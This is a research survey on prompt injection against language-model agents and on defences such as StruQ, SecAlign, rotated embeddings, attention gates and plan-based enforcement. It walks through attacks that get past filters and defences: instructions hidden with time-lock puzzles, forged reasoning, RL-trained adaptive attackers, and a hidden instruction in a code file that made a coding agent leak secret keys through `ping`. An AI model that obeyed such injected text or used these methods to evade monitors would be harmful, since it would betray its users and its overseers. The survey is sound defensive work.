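A separation can be perfectly conditioned and still fail because the network learned it from too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is a list of d numbers. The average list is θ for one class and −θ for the other, where θ has Euclidean length √d. Each number also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise is equally large in every direction, so its covariance matrix has a condition number of 1.

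Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The simplest learner uses a single labelled example as its weights, reversing the signs if the example belongs to the second class. On new examples, the signal adds up over the 10,000 entries while most of the noise cancels, so this classifier is wrong only about 0.005% of the time.

Its weights are mostly noise, though. Their average size is about 4, while the ideal weights, the entries of θ, all have size 1. An attacker who changes every entry of the input by ε in the most harmful direction moves the score by about 40,000ε. A typical score is 10,000, so a change of 0.25 per entry is enough to cancel it. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights, which raises the change the attacker needs to about 0.86 with 25 examples and about 0.99 with 100, close to the limit of 1 for the ideal weights.

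Schmidt and colleagues prove the general result for σ proportional to the fourth root of d. In that case, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs roughly ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, to withstand a change of ε in every entry.

There are signs of the same shortage of training data in photographs. A network trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 classified its whole training set correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Later networks that passed 70% had far more images to learn from, which supports this explanation, although their designs had also improved.

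Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that a shortage of training data can't be the whole problem. If a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can attack every candidate on the training examples and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Each bad candidate is very unlikely to do well by luck, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. For the hard problem that Schmidt and colleagues constructed, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But the list can have 2^d entries, so checking them all can take time exponential in d.

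Extra examples also don't help if the same shortcut works on all of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompt format marks the difference between roles too weakly, so their models learned to rely on task type and position, which are easier cues. If so, a faint tag and a shortcut are partly the same explanation, because the faint tag would have led the network to learn the shortcut that the attack exploits.

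### Separations that are too hard to compute

The search through 2^d candidates raises the last possibility, that a robust separation exists but finding or applying it would take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed such a problem by hiding two well-separated classes in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space. Many averages over the classes look just like averages over Gaussian noise. An algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most known methods do, needs exponentially many of them to learn any robust classifier. Yet a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn one, and a simple linear rule is accurate when there is no attack.

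*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings and the other of 1,000-bit strings that a generator produces from 500-bit seeds.

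The generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The probability that a random string differs from any of these outputs in 100 or fewer places is less than one in a billion. The rule "call a string generated if it is within 50 changes of some output" therefore still works if an attacker flips any 50 bits. But applying the rule directly means checking up to 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and if the generator is secure, no efficient method can tell generated strings from random ones much better than guessing.

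A variant of the example gives the generator a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can separate the classes quickly and robustly. A learner who has only examples can't find such a classifier efficiently unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. Adding a number that reveals the class makes ordinary learning easy, but an attacker can erase that number with a small change. Ordinary accuracy is then nearly perfect but robust accuracy is close to chance, even though the classes are far apart and an efficient robust classifier exists.

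*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies cryptography to filters that screen a language model's prompts. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, and finds the remainder after division by 77. The solver has to do the squarings one after another. But the maker knows that ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴ and that 77 = 7 × 11, and can use this to work out that 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16. Real puzzles use far more squarings and a huge number that only its maker can factor.

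The attack hides a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the instruction with its solution. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. An innocent text generator normally makes random choices between possible next words. The attacker uses the bits to make these choices instead, so the resulting prompt looks like any other from that generator.
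3. The model works out which choices produced the prompt, recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction.

A filter that runs for much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, any polynomial-time filter fails, even a slower one. Ball and colleagues also construct a case in which a filter on the model's output fails even with more computing power than the model.

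The proof assumes that the filter is weaker than the model and can't see its internals. It also needs a model that looks for puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions it finds in them, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. That conclusion is too strong when the problem is identifying where text came from, because the server has a record of which text came from a tool. Software that refuses every upload requested by a tool result doesn't need to detect hidden instructions.

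### Four tests

Four experiments can help to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can compare the tag's effect on the hidden state with the attacker's by measuring how far the state moves when the same text is put in different tags, and how far it moves when the tag stays the same and the text changes. Guo and colleagues measured only the second effect, on 100,000 pairs of clean and attacked runs, dividing the distance between the two states by the length of the clean state. The raw distances could also mislead, because a new topic may move the state a long way without affecting the apparent source. The strength of the tag after a reader has cancelled style is more informative, but measuring it requires training data in which style and tag vary independently.

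Comparing random changes with optimised ones can help show whether a separation fails because the system is ill-conditioned. In such a system, optimised changes do far more harm than random changes of the same size. Robust classifiers can show a similar difference, so the direction of the changes matters too. If the system is ill-conditioned, the attacks that a search finds should follow its weak direction.

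One test is to search for text that makes a readout of the hidden state give the wrong answer, then try the same text on readouts trained in other ways. If they all fail, the hidden state is the likely cause, but if each needs its own attack, the weakness is more likely to be in the readouts.

One test is to strengthen or reverse the tag's trace inside the network and see whether the action changes. Edits of the same size in other directions serve as a control.

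The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Tag left after cancelling style | Changes that cause failure | Attack on the readout | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-conditioned | Faint | Small ones along the weak direction | One text fools many readers | Enlarging the tag's trace relative to other changes |
| Missing | None | None needed, as ordinary inputs fail too | Every reader fails without an attack | Adding a marker |
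| Present but unused | Clear | Those that affect whatever does govern the action | Attacks on the model leave readers correct | Making the action depend on the signal |
| Too few examples or a shortcut | Clear | Those that exploit noisy weights or imitate the shortcut's cue | A better-trained reader resists | More examples, or ones that break the shortcut |
| Hard to compute | Clear, but no efficient reader finds it | Those that erase the easy cue | Every efficient reader fails | A secret key or more computing power |

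### Which findings fit

The best evidence for ill-conditioning as the cause comes from image reconstruction. Genzel and colleagues produced false ellipses in a network's output, and these also appeared under total-variation minimisation. But adding noise during training made another of their networks much more stable, so some of the failures came from the methods.

Heavy compression causes image classifiers to fail in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, and attacks there follow the predicted weak direction. The cause is less clear on photographs, where the gap between people and the best networks could come from ill-conditioning or a lack of data, but not from missing information.

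For language models, information is most clearly missing when a user pastes text without a marker or when the tokenizer converts forged turn markers into real ones. In both cases, restoring the missing distinction prevented many of the failures, as this explanation predicts.

Dong and colleagues' probes for exposure to an attack still detected attacks that had hijacked the agent, which fits the idea of unused information. But exposure is a different label from the source, so this result is weak evidence about the gap between user and tool tags.

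In the most direct edits, Yu and colleagues took an agent that had resisted an injection and replaced its hidden state at one late layer with the state from a hijacked run. The attack then succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% when they used a random direction. So the late state contains information that decides the outcome. The role direction from their controlled prompts had almost no effect on real injections, which suggests that this information is not the role signal their probe had learned to detect.

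An edit could also fail because researchers made it in the wrong place. In another test, Yu and colleagues used a direction calculated from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs. Editing the last token before the action cut the attack success rate from 84.4% to 31.3%, and editing the injected text cut it to 28.1%. The same edit at a random token left it at 83.3%. The layer also mattered. In runs of three or more steps, the rate was 38.6% after a single-token edit at layer 20 and 84.1% after one at layer 24.

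The results of Ye and colleagues look most like the example with tag and style, because their probes followed style over tags from the early layers onward. But the training did not reward the probes for cancelling style, so they resemble the reader along u, which fails whether the cosine is 0.98 or 0.6.

Ye and colleagues' attacks also required no search and no access to the model's weights. They put the forged reasoning in a single message. Adding it to a command hidden in a web page raised the attack success rate to between 56% and 70%. Without it, the rate was at most 2% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. In a chat setting, the unmodified method also worked on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and Minimax-M2 (74%), which come from three other developers.

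Because an attack this crude doesn't have to find a narrow weak direction, its success is easier to explain by a shortcut that many models have learned, which is to treat text that sounds like reasoning as reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results also favour a shortcut, because training on swapped examples greatly improved resistance without any change to the tags. The tags may still be a weak signal, though, since the retrained model began relying on position instead.

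No result so far requires computational hardness to explain it. An ordinary program can read a role tag in one pass, so separating text by its tag is easy. Hardness is more plausible for labels that depend on meaning, such as whether a request is harmful. But the injections in these studies were mostly readable commands, not encrypted ones.

### Does a condition number make sense for text?

The main objection to the whole account is that a condition number describes the effect of small errors, but text is discrete and an injection is not a small change.

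Discrete inputs protect a model only from changes too small to turn one value into another. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples made up entirely of 1s and −1s. Rounding each entry to the nearer of these values removes any change smaller than 1, and a single training example is then enough for a robust classifier. Language models already have this protection, because no input falls between two tokens, but an attacker can replace as many whole tokens as they like. The number of replaced tokens is also a poor measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

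Distance between hidden states is a better choice, but it depends on the coordinates. In the example, the map from tag and style to the hidden state has a condition number of about 10. A matrix can send u and v to perpendicular directions, which lowers the condition number to 1 without adding information. The same matrix magnifies some other changes in the state sevenfold, so the tag is no easier to read if those changes were already there. A condition number for hidden states is therefore meaningful only when the layer, the distance measure and the other changes the reader has to tolerate are specified.

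It also needs an attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker in the example has to keep the page looking innocent, and so can't raise s above 0.5. The cosine is still 0.98, but the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.5 and the reach shrinks from 2 to 0.5. Even the naive reading along u now gives at most −0.51, which has the correct sign. The same hidden states are safe against this attacker but not against one who can reach s = 2.

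If passages have a maximum length, the attacker can choose from only finitely many, so both distances are well defined. Nobody can check them all, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. Finding a close pair proves the gap is no larger than the distance between them, but failing to find one doesn't prove the gap is wide.

No published study appears to report a condition number for role separation, or the angle between the effects of tag and style. In the closest measurement, Yu and colleagues found an angle of 81.2 degrees between their role direction and the directions that identify the channel, meaning whether text arrived through a tool output, a Slack workspace or the agent's memory. Cancelling the channel therefore leaves about 99% of the role direction's length, and other errors grow by about 1%. This separation is very well conditioned, but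 an attacker who writes a tool result controls its style much more freely than its channel.

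## Strengthening the separation and testing it against adaptive attackers

A developer who wants an agent to stop following instructions in web pages can retrain the model to respect the role tags it already receives, change the network so that the tags have a stronger effect, or let software outside the model decide which actions to allow. Several retrained and redesigned models have reached attack success rates near zero, usually against attacks that existed before the defence did. Adaptive attacks, which people design or search for to defeat a particular defence, have often raised the rate above 90%.

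### Measuring separation without an attacker

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a measure of separation that needs no attacker. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Each test case has a task s, some data d and an unrelated request x. A model that separates its inputs should carry out x when it is among the instructions and merely process it when it is in the data. The separation score is the average, over many cases, of

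D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))

where + joins two texts and D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ.

Nobody can compute this over every possible output, so each request comes with a witness, a word that should appear in the output only if the model carries out the request. In one case, the task is to label the sentiment of a comment about a product launch, and a request placed in the data asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", and GPT-4 supplied it after labelling the comment as negative.

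The practical score is the share of cases in which the witness doesn't appear when the request is in the data, counting only cases in which it does appear when the request is among the instructions. A second score, utility, is the share of all cases in which the model carries out the request when it should.

Nine models had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% on SEP, the researchers' dataset of 9,160 cases. These scores somewhat understate how well the models separate instructions from data, because the researchers put the data in the user's message, and models are trained to obey users. Larger models didn't do better. Gemma-2B had the highest score, but it carried out only 36.7% of the requests even when they were among the instructions.

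Telling GPT-4 explicitly which part to obey raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%. GPT-4 had helped generate the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. For the seven open models, fine-tuning raised the average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered the average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama-2 7B's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%.

With a score of 95.3%, GPT-4 still carried out roughly 400 requests that it should have treated as data, though none were written to fool it. In an earlier version of the paper, Zverev and colleagues note that the score describes average behaviour and would probably be lower on adversarial prompts. Like a test of image reconstruction with random noise, it doesn't measure performance against an attacker, who can search for the phrasings that make up the remaining 5%.

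### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changes both the interface to the model and its training. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins. The front end also deletes any copies of these markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because one pass can leave a new copy behind, just as deleting "stop" once from "ststopop" leaves "stop". Like correct tokenizer settings, this gives the model a sign of the source that outsiders can't forge. It is equivalent to an extra measurement in an inverse problem.

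The model then has to learn to use the sign. StruQ leaves half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, it adds an instruction from a different example to the data, if there is any. Sometimes it puts forged markers and a fake answer before the added instruction to make the original task look finished. The correct response is always the answer to the original instruction.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with an injected command to print a particular phrase. The most successful handwritten attack imitated the real markers, and its success rate fell from 96% to 0% on both models. No handwritten attack then succeeded more than 2% of the time. Usefulness hardly changed. A judging model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.2% of the time before and 67.6% after, and it preferred Mistral's 80.0% of the time before and 78.7% after.

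Attacks that search for a suitable injection did much better. In one, another language model writes and refines the injected text. This attack's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. A white-box attack that chooses tokens using gradients still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The attacking model's injections were often related to the user's task, whereas the training had used unrelated instructions. The models may therefore have partly learned to ignore changes of subject, which is another shortcut.

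*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to StruQ's training objective, which makes the right response more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. In a two-class classifier, raising the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, so the right one can become more likely without the model becoming less likely to obey the injection.

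SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same attacked input. The usual method for such pairs, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β·log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β·log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)])

where π(good) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response that follows the user, and π(bad) is its probability for the response that follows the injection. The original model's probabilities are π₀(good) and π₀(bad), σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive constant. Doubling the probability of the good response reduces the loss, and halving that of the bad one reduces it by the same further amount inside the function, so the training rewards the model for moving away from the injection.

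In tests on five models, no handwritten attack succeeded. Attacks that searched for an injection mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at most a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. Chen and colleagues ran these searches with full access to the model, but they used general-purpose algorithms rather than ones designed to defeat the defence.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refines the training method for use in agents. It puts the injection at a random position in the data and uses the original model's own answers as training responses, to change only how the model responds to injections. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

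In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model trained in this way from Llama-3.3. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 23.1% to 2.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose from 53.7% to 67.0%. But when one worked example came before a school mathematics question, the defended model's accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the original model. The defended model often answered the example instead of the final question.

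The same thing happened in conversations. When the user supplied data in the second turn, the defended model followed only 43% of that turn's instructions, while the original model stayed between 97% and 100%. The defended model sometimes treated a later instruction as data for an earlier one. This looks like the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, in which a model treats whatever comes first as the instruction. Shilov and colleagues expect more varied training data to help.

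### Giving each token a sign of its source

An ordinary model gives a word the same initial embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It divides the numbers in the embedding into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The new pair has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, because a·(−b) + b·a = 0. If an embedding has length 1, the instruction and data versions of the same word are now about 1.41 apart.

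Rotating the embeddings strengthens the signal by changing the forward map rather than the method of inversion, much like moving a microphone closer to one speaker. A rotation also preserves all lengths, so it amplifies no errors. But the guarantee holds only for the embeddings, and later layers can still mix the source with everything else.

The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. Compared with models that had only markers and a prompt, the SEP score rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and usefulness stayed about the same for most models. The average attack success rate fell in four sets of indirect injections:

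| Attack set | Markers and a prompt | Rotated data embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Some failures also don't show in the averages. For example, Llama 2 7B's rate in the last set rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

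One experiment supports the claim that the rotation itself helps. The researchers left the trained model unchanged but gave the tokens of an injected request the embeddings for instructions instead of those for data. The model then carried out the request almost twice as often. So strengthening the trace of the source changes what the model does, as the ill-conditioning account predicts. But the shortcut account also predicts this, because a clearer cue is easier to learn.

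An earlier design, which adds a learned vector to the embeddings instead of rotating them, gave almost no average improvement on these attacks. A linear probe on one of its models could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about that of a probe on an ordinary model. With rotation, the accuracy stayed higher. The signal therefore has to survive the later layers as well as be strong at the input.

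The rotation may be hard to use in agents. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed at most 10% of AgentDojo's tasks. This result doesn't show that every version would fail, because it comes from one group's adaptation and the design's inventors had tested it only in single exchanges.

### Restricting attention to untrusted text

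Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, carry the source into every layer. The application labels each token as coming from the system, the model itself, the user or an untrusted source. The network adds a learned vector for the label to the token's embedding and also changes how tokens attend to one another. Normally, the score for attention from token i to token j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the two tokens and d is their dimension. The new score is

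qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(source of i, source of j)

with one number B for each pair of sources. Training starts with a large negative B for attention from the user's or the model's tokens to untrusted ones. Since the network exponentiates these scores, a B of −5 multiplies the weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

The researchers trained four models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 32.5% to 0.7% in a test resembling the training data, and it was at most 0.03% in three other sets of attacks. Much of this improvement came from the training data, since the same model trained without the new components had a rate of 0.8% in the first test and 2.3%, 8.6% and 0.3% in the other three. The components mattered more on Mistral-7B, where they reduced one of the rates from 17.8% to 0.03%.

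Zhang and colleagues also ran two white-box searches against the Llama model. The rates fell from 50.7% to 1.4% in the first and from 48.4% to 1.6% in the second, although the paper's text gives slightly different figures for the second. A judge preferred the defended Llama model's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, close to an even split, but preferred the defended Mistral model's answers 42.7% of the time.

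But the near-zero rates depend on very precise labels. In both the training attacks and the test split from the same source, the surrounding document is labeled as permitted content and only the injected sentence is labeled untrusted. The model therefore learns to ignore a sentence that someone has already identified as the attack. In a real application, the developer knows that a web page is untrusted but not which sentence in it is malicious, and so would have to label the whole page untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design would then suppress the legitimate text just as strongly.

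The paper calls the attention bias a "physical-level separation", but that term is too strong for a finite bias. An attacker can't change a token's label but may be able to find words whose ordinary attention score is high enough to offset a negative B. Leonard's telephone filter had the same limitation with loud callers.

Shilov and colleagues use a more selective version of this idea. Each layer has many attention heads that do different jobs, and their design gives each head its own learned gates. A gate multiplies the head's attention to tokens from one source by a number between 0 and 1, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a head would give a user's request and an injected command equal attention. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command, the command receives 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of their combined attention. Other heads can still attend to the page,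 so the model can summarise it.

For Llama-3.3-70B, this adds only 46,080 trainable numbers, compared with 349 million in SecAlign's version. The two methods used the same training data, but the gated model kept its ability to handle worked examples and conversations. On AgentDojo, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, the share completed fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

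The gates act somewhat like regularisation, weakening a source of errors by giving up part of what it provides. This can also make an attack harder to notice. In a test that asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, the original model reported 11.0% of them and the gated model 3.1%. With only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, the model reported 28.2%.

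Besides reducing the number of successful attacks, the gates seem to strengthen the separation between roles that the probes of Ye and colleagues measure. On those probes, the gated model was better at identifying tool output and gave injected text a lower probability of being user text.

### Letting the attacker respond to the defence

Robust separation must, by definition, hold for the worst input an attacker can produce, so it should be tested with adaptive attacks. A collection of old attacks contains the worst inputs for old models. After a developer has trained a model to ignore those inputs, the most harmful ones are probably different, and only a new search can find them.

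In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such searches against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks generate candidate texts, score them against the defended system and use the promising ones to produce better candidates. Depending on the defence, the researchers used gradients, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested changes, or reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own results.

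The table shows the results. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to make the model break its rules.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to set trusted and untrusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
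| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer responses that follow the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
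| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time. The StruQ paper had tested an adaptive attack using nine variations on the real markers, and none had succeeded more than 1% of the time. Those variations tested only one way the defence might fail. The reinforcement learning attack could search for others, and most of its successful texts imitated a system prompt.

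The attack on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the text in those results must have caused it. The search for attack texts succeeded 76% of the time without any details of this design. When given full details, it soon found texts that told the model to behave differently when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

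The detectors failed even though the attacker had to fool both the detector and the agent at once. Many successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a stricter detector would also have blocked harmless messages. Dong and colleagues' probe-triggered defence also relies on a detector, and they didn't test it in this way. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

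These results can't be used to rank the defences, because each had its own test. The attackers also had generous resources and, in some cases, information such as a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues defend this, arguing that security shouldn't depend on attackers being unable to pay for a few days of computing. They add that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks during training, which StruQ and Meta-SecAlign don't do.

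Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation more directly. They used RL-Hammer, a method that trains a small language model to rewrite injections until they work on a particular target, and also tested each trained attacker on the other targets. The table gives the success rates on attack goals not used in training.

| Attack | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With attention gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
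|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Trained against SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| Trained against the gates | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| Trained against GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

The results of the fixed attacks don't distinguish the undefended model from any of the others. SecAlign also appears fairly robust against an attacker trained on the undefended model, but the attack success rate triples when the attacker trains against SecAlign itself. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same change raised the success rate from 4% to 82%.

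The highest attack success rate against the gated model was 10%, but the attacker that reached it had trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates reached 3%. It succeeded so rarely during training that it probably had too little feedback to learn from. Its low rate therefore partly reflects a search that got stuck, which also happens in attacks on image reconstruction.

A white-box search was more successful. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol improve an existing attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates, and the result eventually succeeded on half of the test cases. On AgentDojo, this took about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, compared with about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for the undefended model and for SecAlign. The gates roughly tripled the compute this attack needed, which may discourage some attackers but is far from guaranteeing protection.

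### One attempt and many

A company that reports a low success rate for a single attempt may still face frequent break-ins. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. These figures treat attempts as independent, which is not true of real attacks. Repeating a failed text may achieve nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than these figures.

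In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The human result pools many people's attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often one person's first attempt would work.

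The strongest commercial models are harder to attack than they were, but not immune. Shilov and colleagues report that RL-Hammer had earlier succeeded up to 92% of the time against models in the GPT-5 series and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4. Its 36% success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna is much lower, though the tests may not be directly comparable. Shilov and colleagues also cite a large public competition in 2026 in which Claude and GPT models were substantially more robust than the leading models with downloadable weights.

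### Enforcing the separation outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that persistent attackers will always get around defences inside the model, so engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component. An operating system handles a potentially malicious program this way, checking each of its requests for a file or a network connection rather than trying to make the program trustworthy. For an agent, the system would check each action the model proposes before executing it.

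CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025 that Zverev and colleagues mention in *ASIDE*, control the flow of instructions and data in this way. A simple example shows the principle. A user asks an agent to email Priya the total from the March invoice. Before anything reads the invoice, the system turns the request into a fixed plan:

1. Find the March invoice.
2. Extract the total as a number.
3. Send that number to Priya's address in the user's contacts.

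An ordinary program carries out the plan. The program gives the invoice to a model that has no tools, and accepts only a number in return. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send a file of passwords, the model may be completely fooled, but the plan has no step that could send the file. This comes close to the telephone network's separate signalling channel, because the untrusted text cannot affect which action is chosen. The system doesn't have to recover the source of an instruction from a mixture, so the condition number of that recovery no longer matters for this decision.

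The system can also label each value with its source and apply rules to the labels. Suppose Priya's address is not in the contacts and the plan takes it from an email instead. An attacker could then choose the recipient without adding a step to the plan. Under a rule that untrusted text must never determine where private data go, the system would block the message or ask the user to confirm the address.

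The main drawback is that the agent becomes less flexible. A user may ask an agent to handle whatever a customer's email requests, or to install a program by following the instructions on its website. The agent can't fully plan these tasks before reading the untrusted text. If it replans afterwards, the text influences its actions again, so the system has to limit what the new plan may do. Attention gates and rotated embeddings don't solve this problem, since they also treat outside text as something to read rather than follow.

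The rules are also hard to write. A telephone exchange has a small, fixed set of commands, but an agent's permissions depend on a request in everyday language that may change during the work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests reliably into formal rules as an open problem. Asking the user to approve every doubtful action is a weak substitute, because people may approve actions they don't understand.

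A single omission can defeat otherwise sensible rules. Claude Code, a programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable and was on the list of harmless commands. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it passed to `ping`. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. The rules didn't track whether secret data ended up in the address.

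Even perfect rules can't ensure that the data is true. In the invoice example, the attacker can write a false total, or use hidden text to make the reading model return the wrong number. The program then sends that number to the right person, as planned. If the plan allows a written summary instead of a number, the attacker has many more ways to mislead whoever reads it. A label can prove that the figure came from the invoice, but someone still has to check whether it is correct against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the original order.
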